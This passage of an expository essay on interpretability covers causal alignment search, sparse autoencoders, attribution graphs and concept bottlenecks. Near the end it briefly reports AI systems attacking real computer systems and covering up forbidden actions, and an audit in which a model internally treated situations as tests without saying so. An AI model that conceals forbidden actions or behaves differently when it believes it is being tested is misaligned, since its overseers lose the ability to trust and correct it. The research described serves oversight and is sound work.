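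What the hidden units stand for still depends on what the inputs stand for, as Cappelen and Dever's argument implies. If inputs 3 and 4 record the expressions on two faces, units 3 and 4 together stand for "these faces have the same expression". But once we know what the inputs and outputs mean, interventions can show what role the hidden units play.

The third requirement is harder to apply to trained networks, which rarely match a simple model perfectly. If a network treats one unequal pair as equal and therefore gives a wrong answer, we could say either that its hidden units misrepresent the pair or that they correctly represent a stranger property, "equal, or this particular pair". The second description fits the network better, but it implies that the hidden units are never wrong. We can say that they make mistakes only if we prefer a simpler model that fits slightly less well.

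### Concepts spread across units

Someone designed the sameness network so that each concept has its own units. Trained networks often spread a concept over many units instead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network how this can mislead a test. The network says yes only if both of its inputs are 1, which is also the loan network's rule. It has two hidden units and no ReLU:

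h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, with "yes" when this is above 0.

We might guess that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. To test this, we run the network on the base input (0, 1) but replace h₁ with its value on the source input (1, 1). If the guess is right, the network should output yes, as it would if both inputs were 1. But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the output is −0.26, which means no.

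The first test failed because we intervened along the wrong axes. The network keeps the two inputs separate, but not in separate units. Its first layer rotates the point (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂. If we rotate the values back, replace the first coordinate with the source's, and rotate the result forward again, the output is 0.08 and the answer is yes.

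*Distributed alignment search* looks for the right axes automatically. It takes a trained network and a hypothesised causal model, neither of which it changes, and does the following:

1. It starts with some rotation of a layer's hidden values and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each variable of the causal model.
2. It picks a base and one or more sources and works out from the causal model what the output should be after the swap.
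3. It rotates the network's hidden values, swaps the assigned coordinates, rotates back and lets the network finish.
4. It adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the causal model's, and repeats from step 2.

The rotation is an *alignment map*, a function that translates hidden values into the variables of the simpler model. The map has to be invertible so that we can convert back to the network's own values after the swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as also setting aside some coordinates for activity that does not affect the behaviour.

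The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the causal model. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing scores about 50%.

### What the search found in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained feedforward networks with three ReLU layers on what they call the *hierarchical equality* task. This is the sameness network's task, but with each object represented by a random list of numbers instead of a single 0 or 1. The networks were perfectly accurate, even on objects that had not appeared in training. With more than two possible objects, the rival pairing of inputs no longer gives the same answers. For (A, B, C, C), the correct answer is no because only the second pair matches, but the rival circuit outputs yes because A and B both differ from C.

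They tested three hypotheses about what the networks compute before producing the answer. The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy for each. "Blocks of units" means the best result from a search over groups of neighbouring units, without rotation.

| Hypothesised intermediate variables | Blocks of units, layer 1 | Rotated, layer 1 | Rotated, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair match | 60% | 100% | 53% |
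| Whether the first pair match | 64% | 99% | 50% |
| Which object comes first | 50% | 52% | 52% |

No match appeared unit by unit, but after a rotation the first layer matched the two-step circuit almost perfectly. The first two hypotheses don't conflict, because the second is the first with one variable left out. A network could also answer correctly in the third way, by storing the first object and doing everything else in the last step, but the swaps gave no evidence of this.

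Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates for "the first pair match" stored the objects themselves, to be compared later. They searched within those coordinates for the identity of the first object and again did no better than chance. So the network seems to have already computed whether the objects match, and to store that result there without the objects' identities.

The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, a transformer language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. For example, if someone is in a taxi, it follows that they are in a car. A rotation of the ninth layer matched an algorithm with a variable for "the first word implies the second", with an accuracy of 100%. But the coordinates for this variable could be split into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 98%. They therefore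 recorded the two words themselves rather than a judgement about them. Even a perfect score can thus give a wrong idea of how much the network has computed by that layer.

The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same data that the search used to find the rotation, so the search may have created the match instead of finding it. As a control, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. It failed on small networks. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers, the scores rose, although these networks couldn't do the task.

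### How the map can do the work

Maps more complicated than a rotation can make an explanation seem to fit a system that works quite differently. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit with two middle variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first pair of inputs match, but nothing uses it. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs at once, and the output copies D₂.

This circuit doesn't evaluate the two pairs separately and then compare the results. By the test in the first section, D₁ isn't an internal decision, since changing it has no effect on the output. Yet an invertible map can make the circuit look like the two-step one. We read B₁ directly from D₁, and we read B₂ as 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This gives the right values for B₁ and B₂ on every input.

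The swaps work too. Take the base (1, 1, 0, 0) and the source (1, 0, 0, 0) again. On the base, D₁ and D₂ are both 1, so B₁ and B₂ are both 1. We replace B₁ with the source's value, 0, and keep B₂ at 1. The map translates this combination back to D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 0. The output copies D₂, so it is no, as the two-step circuit requires, but only because the map set D₂ to the new answer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something similar is possible very widely. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, then any network matches any algorithm for the same task on every interchange intervention, under these assumptions:

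- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden values in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the hidden values leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output on every input.

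The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since every input produces a different pattern of hidden values, the pattern identifies the input. The map can therefore give each pattern new coordinates, any one of which identifies the pattern. From that coordinate we can look up whatever value the algorithm's variable should have.

A swap then mixes coordinates from different patterns. This usually gives a combination that no input produces, so we can still choose which hidden values it stands for. We work out the algorithm's answer after the swap and assign the combination an unused setting of the hidden values from which the network gives that answer. There are uncountably many such settings and only countably many combinations, so an unused setting always remains. The map now contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce each of them.

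The assumption that different inputs produce different hidden values excludes some networks. The sameness network violates it, since (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) produce the same values in the first layer. That layer loses the information about whether inputs 1 and 3 match, so no map can recover it. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, and they found no collisions in the feedforward networks they tested.

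The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the hierarchical equality experiments using invertible neural networks as the maps. With rotations, the scores fell in the third layer, as before. With the more powerful maps, the scores for the first two hypotheses were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer gave evidence about where the network stores its comparisons. The scores for the third hypothesis stayed near 50%, probably because even these maps were too small. On untrained networks, the most powerful map still scored over 80% for the two-step circuit.

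Another experiment used a language task. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then Kristi gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million parameters learn the task, but the maps nevertheless reached 100% on untrained models of every size.

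When researchers draw bases and sources at random, a network that can't do a task can still pass nearly every test of whether it matches an algorithm that can do it. In these tests, the map can steer the network to hidden values that happen to produce the right output. The network fails when the base and the source are the same input, because the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual wrong answer, but random draws rarely produce such pairs.

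### Limiting the map

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout, even before the model had learned anything. This makes the linear score look more informative. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but admit that they can't justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

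Networks may not store concepts in a way that a rotation can reveal. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, which contain loops, that clearly encode sequences non-linearly. They know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model encodes non-linearly, although some features in such models need several dimensions. If a search limited to rotations fails, the concept might be absent or the network might store it differently.

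A successful search can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can find "parasitic" features, which link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesised variable. In one case, with a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Allowing only linear maps therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

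Some freedom to rotate the hidden values is still desirable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that if we re-describe a network with an invertible function, we can carry a causal abstraction of the original over to the re-described network. Braun and colleagues' linear networks, for example, could have very different hidden values and the same outputs. An explanation tied to individual units would have to change with each network, while one that allowed for the re-description could stay the same.

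Another response is to accept complicated maps but penalise their complexity, so that a good fit with a simple map can beat a perfect fit with a map that contains all the answers. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about *probes*, small models that predict a concept from hidden values. A powerful enough probe can memorise the concept even if the network doesn't use it. Proposals included measuring the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and counting both in bits, but researchers never agreed on a solution.

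Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to require that explanations predict behaviour on new inputs. They accept the theorem, and they think that a network that matches an algorithm under some map, however strange, implements it in a minimal sense, because we can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such match explains much. Suppose a child passes the sameness test with pictures of shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares one judgement of sameness with another. If our explanation is right and she can also tell up from down, she should pass the test with arrows. If she fails, our explanation was wrong, or at least too general.

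An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this requirement. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. A map that contains the answers for Juana and Kristi doesn't help with other names. But a routine test on held-out data isn't enough, because the maps for untrained networks had passed one. The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models handle such variations, for example a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

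But they concede too much when they say that, for one fixed system and a fixed set of inputs, it is hard to demand more than a match under some map. The circuit with the unused variable D₁ has only 16 inputs, and we know its behaviour on all of them. We can still ask whether it evaluates the two pairs separately before producing its output, and it doesn't. Similarly, an applicant refused a loan wants to know what produced that decision, and a map that could make almost any account fit can't show that.

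### Several explanations of one network

Even with sensible limits on the map, more than one explanation can pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, studied networks so small that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and one such part could have several interpretations. A single algorithm could also match different sets of hidden values in the same network.

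Pretrained language models have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that seemed to explain the answers of models from three families, and tested every subset of each group. More than one subset could be sufficient for the same answer. This was common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Switching neurons off by setting them to zero also led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than giving them values from other inputs.

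Some of this variety is harmless because the explanations differ only in detail. "The network checks whether the first pair match" and "the network checks whether each pair match" are both true of the sameness network. The variety matters more when explanations name different causes. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), evidence about which parts of a network produce a behaviour does not hold under reasonable changes to the analysis, and the parts that different analyses pick out are not functionally interchangeable. The paper concerns explanations that an organisation files as evidence. If several analyses are defensible and only one of them mentions the postcode, a bank can file one of the others. A reviewer would need to know which maps and interventions the bank tried, and what the alternatives showed.

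Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing an explanation. They ask whether two networks work in the same way, without saying what that way is. This also helps with another weakness of alignment search, which can test only the algorithms that someone has thought of. (Methods that split a network into sparse parts don't need a hypothesis at the start, but people still have to interpret the parts.)

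Their method first makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, so a variant should work the same way as the original. It then measures how well a linear function can turn one network's hidden values into another's. The score is 0 if a network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, and 1 if it is closer to them only half the time, which means the measure doesn't distinguish the two networks.

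To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built each algorithm into 100 small transformers, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

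On the task with Juana and Kristi, Pythia models scored much higher with each other than with GPT-2 models, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different components. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters appeared to work in the same way, so researchers could study the small one to learn about the large one. The method relies on knowing which components don't matter, and analyses can disagree about that. Researchers also still have to work out what the small model does before they can judge whether the reasons for its outputs are good.

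## Can a trained network be rewritten as parts that people can read?

Alignment search needs a hypothesis to test. If a cancer classifier relies on a faint line that the scanner left on the image, researchers won't look for the line unless they suspect it matters. Other methods start without a hypothesis. They break a network's hidden values or weights into many parts, and people then try to work out what each part does. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) divide this work into decomposition, description and validation. They warn that if the decomposition is bad, even perfect descriptions of the parts won't explain the whole network.

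### Copying hidden values with a few features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to copy the hidden values of the first while using only a few of its own units at a time. These units are its *features*, and it usually has many more of them than the layer has hidden units. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which applies the method to models that control robots, gives the steps for a list of hidden values h:

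1. Encode: z = ReLU(E(h − d) + e), which gives one number per feature.
2. Select: keep the K largest numbers in z and set the rest to zero, which gives a.
3. Decode: ĥ = Da + d, which is the copy.

E and D are tables of weights, and e and d are biases. That autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Many autoencoders skip the second step and add a penalty on activity instead:

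loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

A larger λ accepts more copying error in exchange for less activity.

The three colours stored on two hidden units in the first section show what the penalty does. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature along each colour's arrow and no biases. When the input is green, the encoder computes −1/2 for red, 1 for green and −1/2 for blue, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Only the green feature is active, the copy is exact, and the loss is λ. Another autoencoder might have four features pointing left, right, up and down. It also copies green exactly, but with "left" at 0.5 and "up" at 0.87, so its loss is 1.37λ. Training therefore favours one feature per colour, even without colour labels. This depends on colours rarely occurring together. When green and blue are both present, the first autoencoder recovers each at half strength, and its squared error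 is 1/4.

### Copying a computation

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's values contain, but not how the network computed them. A *transcoder* imitates the computation by predicting a feedforward layer's outputs from its inputs, using a wider layer in which few features are active at a time.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built *cross-layer* transcoders for language models at the AI company Anthropic. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

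aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the input at layer l, and ŷₗ is the prediction for the output yₗ of the feedforward block. JumpReLU sets numbers below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss is the squared error ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖², summed over the layers, plus a penalty of λ tanh(c·wᵢ·aᵢ) for each feature i, where wᵢ is the size of its outgoing weights. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

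| Model | Features in the transcoder | Active per token, on average | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the small model's feedforward blocks with the transcoder, the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest prompts by including only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

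A transcoder could match every output it was trained on and still compute those outputs differently from the original network. If it were trained on the loan network's four applicants, it could learn the version with equal weights, ReLU(a + b − 1), and have no error on them. But with a = 0.5 and b = 1, it would give 0.5 where the network gives 0. Ameisen and colleagues recognise this danger, so they check what they find in the transcoder by intervening on the original model.

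### One sum from input to output

To explain a single prediction, they build an *attribution graph*. They run the model on one prompt, add an *error node* wherever the transcoder missed part of a layer's output, and hold the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. The substitute then gives exactly the original output, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The weight of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activity times the strength of the connection between them.

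Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning program removes the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. People label the remaining features by reading texts in which each one is active and checking which tokens it promotes. They then group features that play the same role.

One of their examples is Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph runs roughly as follows:

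1. Features at the two numbers pick out their last digits, their approximate sizes and the numbers themselves.
2. "Lookup" features combine the two numbers. One is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and others combine approximate sizes.
3. These activate features for properties of the sum, such as "ends in 5" and "is about 92".
4. Together, those activate a feature for "ends in 95", and the model outputs 95.

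The lookup step is there for a mathematical reason. A feature's activity depends on a weighted sum, to which each number contributes separately. If S(x, y) is that sum for the numbers x and y, then

S(1, 4) + S(2, 3) = S(1, 3) + S(2, 4).

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both pairs on the left. But then at least one pair on the right would also activate it, even though those pairs sum to 4 and 6. So the network can't compute the sum of two separate numbers in one step.

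Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual activity. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which kept the correct tens digit but had the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Reversing the features for approximate size disrupted the estimate of the sum but didn't change the last digit. The model evidently has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size, though the graph doesn't predict exactly what happens when one of them is disrupted. These results fit the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues had found in arithmetic, and the graph adds the order in which the heuristics feed into one another.

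### What the graph leaves out

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes, which have no interpretation. The *completeness score* is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from tokens and features. The stricter *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt. On one prompt for the small model, the scores were 0.80 and 0.61, so 39% of the influence began at error nodes. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, they were 0.78 and 0.37. Pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. For an acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and one of 55 nodes had a score of 0.70.

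Explanations can be much worse for unusual inputs. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, the model refused it, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source.

Holding attention fixed causes a different gap. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose B, and the graph traced this choice to the "B" in the prompt. The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that happened in attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen write on the website Neuronpedia that several groups have since rebuilt attribution graphs for openly available models.

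The remaining arrows show cause and effect fairly well over short distances. For pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the substitute model and the original, the results matched reasonably well one layer later and diverged badly over many layers.

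### Splitting the weights

A transcoder is a different network from the one it explains, which makes it hard to relate its features to the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the weights themselves. They write each weight table as a sum of very simple tables plus a small remainder. Each simple table detects one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to the output. Another network estimates how important each part is at each position in a text, from 0 to 1. Training then pushes towards these properties:

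- the parts add up to the original weights;
- few parts are important at any one position;
- removing or weakening the unimportant parts, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged;
- each part is important on few inputs.

The parts have to be removed "in any combination" because their effects can cancel. Suppose one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would miss that each one affects the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the training uses random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones.

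Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters. The result had 9,972 parts in use, with an average of 205 important at each position. The model's error on new text rose from 2.71 to 2.72 with all the parts switched on, and to 2.94 with only the parts of non-zero importance. The second increase is substantial, because the original model had already reached an error of about 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

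The decomposition also didn't withstand a determined search for damaging combinations. The divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160, compared with about 67 when all the weights are set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but the parts fall well short of the stated ideal.

The method appears to avoid *feature splitting*, in which a larger transcoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, looked for a feature active on all twelve prompts they had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They found none, so it is doubtful that any single feature means "say 'during'". When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders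 used nearly all their features. Their parts also gave lower error than transcoders with the same number of active elements, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained for the same objective.

*Weight-sparse training* simplifies the original network, so no substitute is needed. After each training step, for instance, the procedure can keep the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the digit-recognising network from the first section, each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights. If 99% of them were zero, a unit would depend on about eight pixels. Woods and colleagues suggested this kind of training to shorten their exact conditions. Because people would be reading the network's own connections, there would be no error terms. But forcing weights to zero can reduce accuracy, and a newly trained sparse network doesn't explain the dense one that a hospital or bank already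 uses. People would also still have to work out what the eight pixels have in common.

### Testing the labels

In one common test of readability, a language model sees several texts that activate a feature and has to pick out an *intruder*, the one text that doesn't. With five texts, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored parts with an importance below 0.1, their parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features. This result shows that the texts that activate a part have something in common, but not that anyone has named it correctly.

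Researchers can also check a feature's name in arithmetic, because they can run every sum in a range. Ameisen and colleagues had concluded from ordinary texts that one feature meant "the sum ends in 5". Running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 showed that it meant "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 37 + 58. The researchers ask how much worse such errors must be for features that represent dozens of shades of refusal, where no complete list of cases exists.

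In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features to concepts that people had marked in images, then tested whether the matching feature changed between pictures that differ in exactly one attribute. Autoencoders of moderate size did best, and adding more features could make the match worse. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger transcoders scored better on two readability measures that use language models as judges. The results don't strictly conflict, because the two groups studied different kinds of model. Still, a narrower feature can easily be more coherent to a judge and further from any concept that people use.

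Another approach is a *natural language autoencoder*, in which one language model describes a list of hidden values in words and a second rebuilds the values from the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reward the pair only for accurate rebuilding. The descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped reveal cases where the model's hidden values represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this, and other methods corroborated these findings. But the training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, and the values can contain information that the network never uses.

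Several results from 2026 count against relying on labelled features. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied models that researchers had given hidden quirks. It left sparse autoencoders out of its main results because they produced so much noise on prompts unrelated to the quirk that little valid signal remained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder can function well without having reproducible features. If a "postcode" feature appears in one training run but not the next, its absence is poor evidence that the network ignores postcodes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the disagreement about these methods to differences in studies' goals and baselines. It assesses separately whether features are meaningful, faithful to the mechanism, and useful.

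### Were the original units readable all along?

Researchers developed these substitutes because single hidden units seemed to have too many unrelated meanings. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, now disputes this. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret about 1.7% of a language model's units by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, the estimate is that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (The audits count a unit's positive and negative activity separately.)

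Cammarata thinks many of a unit's apparently unrelated meanings developed from one original meaning. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as one job, and the essay is presented as a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a second Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of unit activations raised one type of model's error by only 2.9%. If both findings hold up, researchers could study many networks directly, without a substitute and its error terms.

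But readable units are not always the best tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose units whose activity seemed to indicate harmful text and used them as detectors. The units generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than simple classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who has labelled examples may therefore be better off training a classifier, though the units don't need any.

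### What the research teams now aim for

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can't rely as much on reading it. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

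Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress by experiment. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved "lens", a single linear map for each layer that shows which concepts a model is representing there. Like some other newer tools, it isn't meant to list the network's parts.

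These changes mean that two of the leading teams no longer treat a complete, readable account of a network as their main goal. The changes don't show that a full decomposition is impossible, and Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. An investigator can learn why a model attacked a server from a partial account, as long as it includes the relevant cause.

### From a label to a reason

A decomposition can uncover a cause that nobody suspected, such as the scanner's line, and people can then object to it, but whether they do may depend on its label. Suppose a network for deciding loans has a feature that is active for applicants from favoured postcodes. Someone who reads a sample of these applications might call the feature "favoured postcode", "good neighbourhood" or "reliable borrower". All three labels could fit the sample, but only the last sounds like a good reason to lend. We can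 test that label by finding applicants from favoured postcodes who have repeatedly failed to repay. If the feature is just as active for them, "reliable borrower" is the wrong label, and a bank that cites it is giving a justification that the network doesn't use.

A label can also be correct but too coarse. Ameisen and colleagues say their own labels are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active. If a doctor approves of "ragged edge" as a reason for a diagnosis, that approval doesn't cover whatever else activates the feature with that label.

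Refusals are also hard to explain because an attribution graph normally shows only active features. The applicant (1, 0) was refused for lacking a favoured postcode, so a "favoured postcode" feature would be inactive and missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a model that declines to answer questions about unknown people, so they compared prompts about a known and an unknown name and examined the features active in either. A bank could likewise compare the refused applicant with one who differs only in postcode.

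Sometimes the parts together give a good reason, even if nobody would have taught it. Most people learn to add 36 and 59 by carrying a 1. The model instead combines an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5. The only whole number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two findings justify the answer if the estimate is accurate enough. The graph identifies the findings, but we need arithmetic to show that they support the answer. For "favoured postcode", a similar argument would have to come from lending standards, because a correct label doesn't provide one.

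## Can a network be built or trained so that its explanation produces its prediction?

An attribution graph describes a trained network, so people have to check whether the description is right. Designers can instead decide before training what the explanation should be based on. They can route the prediction through concepts that doctors or lenders already use, calculate the prediction from the explanation itself, or penalise the network during training for relying on features that people have marked as irrelevant.

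### Predicting through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, as mentioned earlier, the prediction depends only on concepts that people chose in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried this on 36,369 knee X-rays. The answer is the severity of osteoarthritis, graded from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The prediction is

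ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the X-ray x into ten concept scores and f turns the scores into a grade. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have a unit for each concept and train each unit to match the radiologists' ratings.

These concepts justify a grade well because radiologists use the same signs to assign it. If the network correctly identifies a bone spur and therefore predicts a higher grade, the bone spur is both a cause of the prediction and a good reason for it.

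A radiologist can also correct the network. If it mistakes a bright flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can change that one score, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the ratings on file. Correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error (root mean square) from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. No radiologist used the system, so the test doesn't show how well people would choose what to correct.

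The two parts can be trained separately, with f learning from the true concept values. In *joint* training, they learn together by minimising

loss = L(ŷ, y) + λ[L(ĉ₁, c₁) + … + L(ĉₖ, cₖ)]

where y is the true answer, the c's are the true concepts, and a hat marks a prediction. A small λ gives the concepts little weight. When Koh and colleagues set it to 0.01 for the X-rays, replacing the scores with the true values made the grades slightly worse, so the scores no longer meant what their labels said.

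### How extra information gets into a concept

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Imagine a lending network whose first part scores one concept, "verified income", and counts scores above 0.5 as a yes. It gives 0 to applicants without a verified income, 0.6 to those with one but no favoured postcode, and 0.9 to those with both. The second part approves applicants who score above 0.8. The yes or no is correct for every applicant, but the postcode decides which applicants with a verified income get a loan. If a loan officer confirms the income of an applicant who scored 0.6 by setting the score to 1, the refusal becomes an approval, even though the network had already classified the income correctly.

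This is called *leakage*. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the amount by which a network's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. In an experiment from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", which allows at most 50% accuracy. The network reached 69%, so the leakage was 19 percentage points.

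Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept part first, without reference to odd and even, so training on that task can't have put the information in the scores. Their explanation is that a score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 might lie closer to that boundary than a 0, and the second part can learn to use such differences.

Joint training further encourages leakage, where a concept's score carries information about more than that concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained networks to grade knee arthritis using only one concept at a time. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained networks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single score must have carried information about other signs of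 arthritis. Networks whose parts were trained separately had errors much closer to those from the true values.

### The case of the birds

Researchers most often test concept bottlenecks on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as beak shape and wing colour. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained ordinary classifiers on the concepts that people had marked in each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while researchers commonly report over 70% for concept bottlenecks.

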